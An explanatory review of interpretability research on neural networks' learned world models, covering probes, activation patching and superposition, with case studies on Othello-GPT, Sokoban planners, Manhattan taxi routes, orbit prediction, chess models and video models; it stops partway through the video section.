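# Making the learned world models of AI systems readable, and whether this can keep pace with their capabilities

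## What a learned world model is, and what it would mean to read one

A world model is an internal representation of the states of some part of the world and how those states change. People have long written these models by hand, as with the equations behind a weather forecast. A neural network, which is a program made of many simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable weights, can instead learn one by training on enough records of a board game, a city or a conversation. The learned model represents whatever produced those records, but it consists of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability research tries to translate those numbers into terms that people can read and check.

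### From text to activations

Most of today's language models are transformers, which run the same sequence of steps for every piece of their input. The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) follows a single token through the steps after that. At first, the token's list doesn't depend on the words around it, so "bank" starts with the same list in a text about loans as in a text about rivers. The list then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The first, the attention layer, compares the token with the tokens before it and copies over information from those that match best. Earlier words such as "water" and "mud" can shift the numbers for "bank" towards the meaning "riverside". The second layer, a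 small network called a multi-layer perceptron, works on one token at a time. It combines the information from the attention layer and adds associations stored in its weights, such as the link between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco. After the last block, a final calculation turns the list into a probability for every token that could come next.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one point while processing one input. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network computes new activations for each input.

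The running list that belongs to each token has a name of its own, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the stream after layer ℓ as

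hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where Fₗ stands for everything that layer computes. The final stream is therefore the original list plus one contribution per layer. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever a layer has added stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. Anyone looking for a fact inside a transformer tends to look in the residual stream first.

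Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. An algorithm runs the network on a stretch of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually followed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need to design only this process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the difference helps to predict the next token.

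Elhage and colleagues compare interpreting a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, although a network never had readable source code. Training can also produce methods that are quite unfamiliar to people. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) using a Fourier transform, which represents data as a sum of waves. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

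### States and the rules by which they change

Take a robot vacuum cleaner. The state of its world might be its position on a floor plan, and the rule of change gives its next position once the motors have turned. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the rule as a probability distribution,

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

which reads: the next state depends on the present state sₜ and the action aₜ. The robot rarely has the state itself. It has observations, such as camera images, which depend on the state and usually reveal only part of it.

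Researchers have a more precise test for the states than for the rules. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a network contains a world model if some simple function turns its activations into a simplified description of the world that matches the one a person would get by looking at the world directly. For the vacuum cleaner, the position computed from the activations has to match the position on the floor plan. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work. They also don't infer a world model from good performance, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be odd to call that table a model of the game.

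Explicit world models are systems trained to predict the next observation of a scene, usually given an action. Many work on video. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) works in text, using the history of a session and an agent's latest command to predict what the terminal, web page or phone would show next. An engineer can use an explicit model to simulate what would follow from an action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes implicit world models as having predictive structure embedded in representations or policies, with no separate function to query.

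A language model trained only to predict text is the main example of an implicit world model. Text can teach something about the world because much of it records events and their consequences, and *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) treats language as a partial, indirect observation of changing states. According to the paper, world models derived from text should be stronger on abstract, relational and causal matters than on precise quantities or perception. Zhu cites a network trained on Othello games as evidence that implicit world models do arise, but warns that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

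An explicit world model is not necessarily readable, since a video predictor's activations are as unlabelled as a chatbot's. Li and colleagues also note that networks sold as "world models" do not necessarily contain one by their definition. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) addressed the readability problem by changing the training. The network was rewarded for keeping a player's vertical position, velocity and rotation easy to decode, and these did become easier to decode.

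### What a system represents and what it aims at

Suppose two robot vacuum cleaners have the same floor plan and the same rule of motion, but one must clean the kitchen and the other must find the front door. Someone could read the same position from both machines and still not know where either was heading. In Zhu's notation, a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, g), chooses the action given the history so far, hₜ, and the task, g, while a separate reward function measures progress on the task. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives a standard definition that counts the reward model as part of the world model. The narrower sense, which excludes it, is more useful for judging interpretability because it keeps success at reading beliefs from being mistaken for success at reading goals.

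A language model's policy and its world model are hard to separate physically. Zhu shows that next-token prediction over records of actions and observations trains both the policy and the rule for how the world changes in one set of weights. Separating them is harder still because a model of a conversation has to represent what the speakers want, so its world model includes other people's goals. The model's own goals may well leave readable traces too, but a researcher has to look for those separately. Beckmann and Queloz list internal representations tied to a model's own output, including one for refusing to answer.

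### Three depths of reading

A researcher can read a world model at three depths. The first is decoding, which means recovering a fact from activations. The second is mechanism, which means explaining how the network computes and then uses that fact. The third and most demanding is completeness, which means also showing that the explanation leaves out nothing relevant.

The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact off a network's activations. Say the network is processing stories about a room, and the fact is whether the door is open. The researcher collects activations from many stories where the answer is known, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes

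P(open) = σ(w · x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the activation had only three numbers, a fitted probe might have w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. For a story that produces x = (1.5, 0.2, 1.0), the sum is 3 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.3, and σ(2.3) is about 0.91, so the probe predicts "open". For a story that produces x = (0.1, 1.2, 0.4), the sum is −1.8 and the probability of "open" is about 0.14, so the probe predicts "closed".

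The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the answer itself even if the network does not represent it. Even a simple probe can mislead if the fact is already easy to read from the input. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can find the fact in the raw input. For example, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding geography in a language model's activations does not by itself show that the network computed it. They call a world model "emergent" if the fact is also not simply present in the output. A sentiment classifier's representation of sentiment is not emergent, because sentiment is what the network is trained to output.

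A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the fact, because the information might lie in a part of the activation that later layers ignore. Researchers test for this with interventions, in which they change an activation and see whether the network's behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. Li and colleagues describe an early case from 2017, involving a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its makers found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

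A common form of intervention, activation patching, puts a number on the effect. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a clean run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and a corrupted run with the Colosseum in its place, which does not. The researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted one and measures how much of the lost probability comes back:

Effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

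If "Paris" had a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.68 after patching, the effect would be (0.68 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.75. Researchers can move from decoding the fact to describing the mechanism behind it by repeating this for many components and tracing which ones carry the fact and which later ones depend on it.

A high score doesn't rule out other pathways, since large models often do the same job in several places. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore judge a proposed mechanism separately on faithfulness and completeness. It is faithful if the network performs as before when the researcher disables everything outside it, and complete if it includes every pathway the network uses for the task. Li and colleagues define completeness more strictly for world models, requiring that the simplified description alone determine the output. The sentiment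 neuron fails this test because it shifts the tone of a review without determining the next character. They think complete world models are achievable for synthetic tasks such as modular addition but unlikely ever to be found in ChatGPT, where they expect at best local models that hold only for some subjects.

A researcher can find a real mechanism in a network and still mispredict its behaviour, because the network may combine a sound world model with a collection of shortcuts. If the researcher found only the world model, their predictions would be correct until an input made the network use the shortcuts instead.

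### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Finding the sentiment neuron was lucky, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. This makes it hard to read networks one neuron at a time, as early researchers had hoped to do. The standard explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents one describable thing.

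*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the idea in very small networks, including one with five features and only two dimensions. The five features can be drawn as arrows from the centre of a circle, evenly spaced at 72 degrees. Switching on one feature at full strength then produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, and negative readings on the other two. Setting every reading below, say, 0.35 to zero removes all of this interference. But when several features are active together, their false readings add up and can exceed the threshold. So the arrangement works if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input, and if the network can tolerate small errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are the natural candidates for overlap, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Large networks have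 far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition would explain why a neuron looks like a jumble even when the network's features are tidy, because the neuron is one axis of the space and the features point along other directions. Superposition is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition, and that methods designed to undo it can return interpretable features even where it is absent. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the theory may turn out to be false.

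Linear probes partly avoid the problem because they read directions rather than single neurons. But the researcher has to choose in advance which fact to look for. A probe for whether a door is open won't reveal what else the network keeps track of.

### What people hope to gain

One hope is to predict what a system will do in untested situations. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding to include using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. Testing alone has trouble supporting such predictions. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes a self-driving vehicle that engineers validate under particular conditions, but which then meets worse visibility or a degraded sensor. Good average predictions do not show that it will stay safe in those new conditions.

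People also hope to find hidden faults. Image models have recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, an error that would raise their scores on a test set full of such photographs. In more capable systems, researchers would also like to detect reasoning that leads to dangerous behaviour before the behaviour occurs. Some people hope to add to science directly by reading what a network has learned. A network that predicts protein structures better than any person, for example, presumably represents something about proteins that biologists have yet to discover.

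These hopes require different depths of understanding. Decoding might be enough to extract a useful piece of knowledge, because scientists can then check it against nature. Ruling out a hidden fault requires a nearly complete reading, since the fault may be in any part left unread. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that the field still had considerable progress to make on most of its goals.

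Meanwhile, AI systems are becoming more capable, so methods for reading them have to keep up. Can researchers learn to read world models deeply enough to matter before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable of changing society as much as the industrial revolution did?

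## Board games read out of small networks: Othello and Sokoban

Board games are a good test of methods for reading world models, because anyone with the list of moves can work out the true position and compare it with a probe's output. The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, a transformer with about 25 million weights.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves does not directly show the colour of the disc on each square.

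### Decoding a board from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network only on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and nothing in it indicated that C4 lies next to B4. The main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves, so training rewarded the network for learning which moves were legal, but not which were good. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy trained on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

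They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer, which can combine activations nonlinearly, misclassified as few as 1.7%. If these probes had been computing the board themselves, they should also have done well on the untrained network, but they misclassified about 26% of squares there.

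To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They adjusted an activation in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc on one chosen square, then did the same in the later layers, which would otherwise have restored the old board. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions and counted each missing or extra move as an error. Over 1,000 edits, the average fell from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Each wrong move displaces a right one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 is about six wrong moves per hundred edits.

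In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, so the training data could not have included it. Errors in these cases still fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was inherently nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, attributed the low accuracy of linear probes to the labels. When they trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

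The square D5 shows why. In these papers' notation, letters are rows and numbers are columns, and the game starts with white on D5 and E4 and black on D4 and E5. Suppose black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 against E5 and turns it black. White replies at C6, trapping the disc diagonally against E4 and turning it white. Black then plays D6, trapping it against D4 and turning it black again.

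| Position | To play | D5 by colour | D5 by owner | D4 by colour | D4 by owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | White | Yours | Black | Mine |
| After C5 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |
| After C6 | Black | White | Yours | Black | Mine |
| After D6 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |

Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to play and −1 when white is. Then

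colour = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. After C5, for instance, D5 has m = −1 and t = −1, which gives +1, or black.

A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, am + bt + c. To recover the colour, this sum must be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases (m and t both +1, or both −1) require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add to give c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which add to give c < 0. Both cannot hold, so if the residual stream contains only m and t, no linear probe can recover the colour, but a nonlinear probe can by computing the product mt.

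The linear colour probe still reached 75% accuracy because it could identify the empty squares. About 53% of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%.

The network's coding makes sense in hindsight, since the rules are the same for both players once "black" and "white" become "mine" and "yours". The first team tested the categories that seemed natural to people, which made a simple representation look complicated. Nanda and colleagues warn that this can happen with probing in general.

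The new directions also made editing easier. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues simply added its direction to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

where p is the probe's direction for, say, "D5 is mine" and α sets the strength. In the example, white has two legal moves after D6, namely C4 and E6. If D5 were white, B5, D3, D7 and F5 would be legal too, so a successful edit should put all six at the top of the network's predictions. Over 1,000 tests of this kind the average error fell from 2.72 to 0.10, as good a result as the older and more laborious method gave. Edits that erased a disc did better still, at 0.02.

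In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

### What a probe score is worth

A score of 99.6% sounds decisive, but some of it might come from information that is easy to get from the moves without any network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little until it is compared with two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already allow. The ceiling is the best score that the full input could support. The normalised score is then

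U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means the probe found nothing beyond the simple features, and 1 means it found everything there was to find.

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg trained ordinary classifiers on a summary of who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, leaving out all the flips. These classifiers got 81% of squares right in the mine/yours coding. Garg's linear probe scored 0.986, so

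U = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93

or 0.92 with Garg's unrounded figures. The linear probe for black and white scored 0.745 against a floor of 0.80, for a normalised score of −0.30. A reader would have done better to ignore the network and use the list of who placed each disc.

The result depends heavily on the choice of floor. Garg's nonlinear colour probe scored 0.89, which is 72% of the way from floor to ceiling if the floor uses only the square's position and the move number, but 45% if it also uses who placed each disc. The lower figure probably understates how well the network represents the board, because Garg trained on far fewer positions than the original researchers did. With the same floor, Li and colleagues' accuracy of 98.3% would give about 90%. But a classifier that also roughly estimated which discs had been flipped would raise the floor and lower all these percentages.

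The correction weakens some results outside Othello more. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from the activations of Meta's chatbot Llama-2-Chat had scored between 94% and 98%. Garg got between 92% and 98% from the wording of the conversations alone. Language models had written these conversations to reveal the attributes, so the scores can't show whether the chatbot represents its users. The correction affects probes for whether a statement is true much less. After training on comparisons of numbers, they scored 97% on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier given only the wording scored 49%.

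When the data change, a probe's score can fall because its ceiling falls, even if the representation is no worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. The probe's R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on noisier studies. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the normalised score hardly changed (0.78 before and 0.82 after).

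As for whether Othello-GPT uses its board, the best evidence is still the editing.

### From moves to board, and from board to moves

Whether a square is empty is the easiest part of the board to compute, since a square stays empty until its name appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the first layer, attention heads (the parallel units that do the layer's copying) carry earlier moves forward. A probe for whether a square is empty improves from 76.8% to 98.9% after this step. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the mine/yours coding.

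Working out which player owns each disc is harder. A person would replay the game and flip discs move by move, but an eight-layer network cannot carry out sixty such steps in a row. The network does represent which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the direction that represents a flip for one disc, the network's predictions largely matched the board on which that disc had not flipped.

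Individual neurons compute part of the board state. Lin and colleagues (2024) described one that follows a rule about a single line of squares: if the last move was A4 and discs stand on B4 and C4, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a branching series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond.

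In layer 5, where many neurons detect patterns that make a move legal, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) with an R² above 0.7. Singh and colleagues then replaced well-predicted neurons with the trees' output, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead. The short rules therefore seem to capture most of what these neurons contribute.

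### Two sets of rules in one network

Large models have to learn from many sources that follow different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) built a small version of this problem by training networks on pairs of Othello-like games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player can place a disc on any empty square next to one of their own.

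These networks mostly used one shared representation of the board for both games. Probes trained on one game could edit the other game's board almost as well as its own probes could. Chawla and colleagues also paired ordinary Othello with a copy that had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The two sets of board directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but rotating one set to fit the other raised this to 0.98. Rotating random directions to fit gave only 0.68.

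Sharing becomes a problem when the same opening is legal in both games but leads to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles this for ordinary Othello and the first variant. The multi-layer perceptron in layer 4 writes a signal on the squares where the two boards differ, and a single attention head in layer 5 passes this signal to that layer's perceptron. On ambiguous openings, the network gave some probability to moves legal in only one game, and about 48% of that probability went to ordinary Othello. By steering the circuit, the researchers could raise this share to 68% or cut it to 1%.

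Removing the circuit only lowered the probability the network put on legal moves from 99.9% to 96.4%. But it raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%, more than a hundredfold. Someone who tested the network only on typical positions could easily miss that it had lost its means of telling the two games apart.

Chawla and colleagues tested only one architecture and only equal mixtures of two games. They also found a different arrangement for the variant with disappearing discs, where long ambiguous openings almost never occur in training. On those openings the network defaulted early to ordinary Othello and its representation of the other board degraded, with 67% of squares readable compared with 99% for the ordinary board.

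### Reading the rules as well as the position

A probe for the current board does not read the rules for how the board changes. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for three rules of Othello in the original network: a player must use an empty square, must trap a disc and must wait for their turn. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move had broken.

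These probes learned from labelled violations, which nobody would have for an unfamiliar system. So Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs only a record of legal games. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next,

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

where zₜ is the activation at move t. It then compares each shift with what is usual at that point in a game, and flags a move if the shifts from there on are unusually short compared with those just before. Given one illegal and one legal move at random, the detector scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

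Accuracy rose to about 75% when Cao and colleagues first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Both figures are too low for a dependable alarm. They also did not edit the activations, so they found traces of rule-breaking but did not show how the network applies the rules. The difference matters in practice because a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games sometimes predicts different moves for identical boards.

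### Plans in Sokoban

Othello-GPT doesn't need to plan, because it only predicts which moves are legal. Planning matters in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied Sokoban-playing recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves and run several rounds of computation before each move. These networks learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and nobody gave them a planning procedure.

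Bush and colleagues' 2025 paper *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used linear probes to read two facts about every square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the map, these facts form a plan. The arrows appear before the player makes the moves, and over successive rounds they spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The researchers could make the network follow a different route by adding that route's arrows to the activations.

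*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, also from 2025, by Taufeeque and colleagues, describes how the network plans. The network's activations form stacked grids, called channels, with one number for each square of the map. Some channels represent movement in a particular direction, so a run of active squares in one of them is a stretch of planned path. Small blocks of weights, applied across the whole grid, extend the path forwards by activating the next square, and others extend it backwards. When two routes compete, the more strongly active one tends to survive and the other fades.

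The Sokoban network plans for each box separately, and each of its layers keeps its own version of the plan. A textbook search program would instead keep a description of the whole warehouse and update it after each imagined move. The network's weights that extend a path act as a rough rule for how the world changes, while the path itself records what the network is about to do. Reading Othello-GPT's internals gives no comparable record of upcoming actions.

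### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call their reverse engineering partial, and Othello-GPT is also only partly reverse engineered after four years. In its layer 5, 1,135 of the 2,048 neurons have no short rule that meets Singh and colleagues' threshold. A rule that just meets the threshold still leaves 30% of a neuron's variation unexplained.

Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that their rules linked to a specific pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a given move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the move legal. So the rules had identified relevant neurons, but in about two-thirds of cases other parts of the network still supported the move. Singh and colleagues also point to circuits for flipping discs, described by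 Maar in 2025, that don't work by rules of this kind.

The second half of the game is less well understood. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. It may be using shortcuts, since most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves by then. But editing the network's internal representation of the board late in the game still changes its predictions as expected, so the network still uses the board. The researchers could not tell whether the network puts less computation into the full board because shortcuts are enough, or uses shortcuts because the board is hard for it to compute.

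Most of the successes also began with a researcher who knew what to look for. In 2024, Huben and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels, on Othello-GPT. Because they already knew the game, they could tell that the method had found only 9 of 180 board features.

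## Street maps, orbits and video: good predictions without a coherent world model

Researchers could find a board inside Othello-GPT because the network had learned to represent one. But a network can also predict well with an internal model that contradicts itself, and then even the best tools will not find a coherent map or a physical law inside it. Several groups have built tests for this problem, most of which examine only the network's behaviour.

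### Testing a map from the outside

A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a model keeps track of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is legal if its column has room. If the columns are 1,000 discs deep, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

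Vafa and colleagues therefore compare the continuations a model allows after two different histories. These should be the same if both histories lead to the same state. If the histories lead to different states, at least one continuation is legal after only one of them, and the model should allow it only after that one.

Take a town with four junctions at the corners of a square. A and B are on the north side, with C south of A and D south of B. Two-way streets join A to B and C to D, and a one-way street runs south from B to D.

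| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A | East (to B) |
| B | West (to A), south (to D) |
| C | East (to D) |
| D | West (to C) |

A taxi that starts at A can reach D by driving east and south, or by driving east, west, east and south. Either way, it can then legally go only west. If a model allows only west after the short route but also allows south after the long one, it isn't treating D as a single place. A pair of routes to the same place scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both and 0 if it doesn't. The average over such pairs is called compression precision.

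Suppose one taxi drives east and west, returning to A, while another drives east, south and west, reaching C. Both can only go east next, so a test of the next turn can't distinguish A from C. The continuations "east, south" and "east, west, east, south" can, because they are legal from A but not from C. Any other continuation of up to four turns that is legal only from A begins with one of these. If a model correctly allows "east, south" only from A but allows the longer sequence from both, it captures one of the two real differences, so its distinction recall is 0.5. If it also wrongly allows an immediate turn south from A but not from C, only one of the two differences it produces is real, so its distinction precision is also 0.5.

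### The streets of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-route network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

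| Test | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Linear probe finds current junction | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Even the random-route network, which told different places apart almost perfectly, treated the same place as different places half the time. The researchers then drew the map implied by its routes, using an algorithm that kept to real streets whenever it could. The map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors alone do not explain the distortions in the network's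 map.

These flaws mattered when the taxis had to take detours. The researchers replaced some turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to the destination. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of the shortest-route network's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-route network still produced 97% valid routes with half the turns replaced.

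A probe could recover the taxi's position from the shortest-route network 91% of the time, but the network didn't use one consistent set of streets. A researcher who had only run the probe might have concluded that the network had a map.

The scores depend on the choice of threshold, because a continuation counts as allowed only if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. A network trained on shortest routes may give legal but wasteful turns a lower probability than that. Some of its low scores may therefore reflect a bias toward short routes rather than a failure to learn the streets, though this wouldn't explain why its own routes became invalid after a detour.

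Othello-GPT did well on the same tests when trained on random games. The version trained on championship games did badly, and failed immediately when the researchers forced it into unusual moves.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton explained those shapes with a law that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law behind them. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new sequences almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

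Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it further on a small new dataset, to output forces instead of positions. A network that already organised orbits by mass and distance should have needed few examples, but its forces were poor even for our own solar system.

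The researchers also searched for the formula that best fitted the network's forces in five different samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different wrong formula. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

In a more general version of the test, the researchers fine-tuned networks on many small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the state. On Othello, a transformer trained on games gave matching answers for identical boards 70% of the time, compared with 71% for an untrained one. This is compatible with the evidence that editing Othello-GPT's internal board changes its moves. A network could use a board to choose its next move, which the editing experiments test, without reusing it in a new task,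 which fine-tuning tests.

A failed search for Newton's law also doesn't prove that a network has no coherent model of orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained their own transformers on simplified orbits and varied how many past positions each could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions the pattern reversed, and the R² for the force was about 0.999. Someone who probed the 100-position network only for forces would have missed that it represented orbits more precisely as ellipses, as Kepler did.

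The original network probably didn't have a neat Keplerian model either. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used a linear readout to recover the coordinates from its learned token embeddings (the lists of numbers it looks up for each token). The R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. They acknowledge that a better map could be stored nonlinearly.

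### Legal games that provoke illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for legal chess games that would make a model predict an illegal move. They trained 24 transformers, some on random legal games and others on games between people or chess programs. The models with the most training data predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games.

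An automated adversary then played White against each network. On each turn, it picked the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. This test needs no threshold, because a single illegal reply proves that the network's rules are wrong.

None of the 24 networks was fully reliable. Starting from 1,000 openings, the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. The rate was about 39% against a network trained on 16 million human games, but rose to 86% when games began with 30 random legal moves by each side. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this second network had seemed reliable because its moves kept leading games towards familiar positions.

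Balogh and Jelasity also found little sign that the networks used the boards that probes decoded from them. Choosing moves to confuse the probe was a weak way to provoke mistakes. When it did work against the networks trained on the most data, the decoded board was accurate enough in 81% to 98% of cases to show that the network's move was illegal. A monitor reading that board would have had an accurate position and still not have predicted the mistake. However, the study probed only the last layer, and a network may use its board in earlier layers, as the Othello edits suggest.

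### Physics in video models

An explicit world model is built to predict the next observation, but that doesn't always make it easier to check. Meta's V-JEPA predicts missing parts of a video as activations rather than pixels. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that this leaves no reconstructed picture to inspect.

Researchers can still measure how wrong its predictions are. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, borrowed a method from studies of infants. They showed V-JEPA pairs of nearly identical videos, one of them physically impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. They then computed

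surprise = ‖predicted activations − actual activations‖

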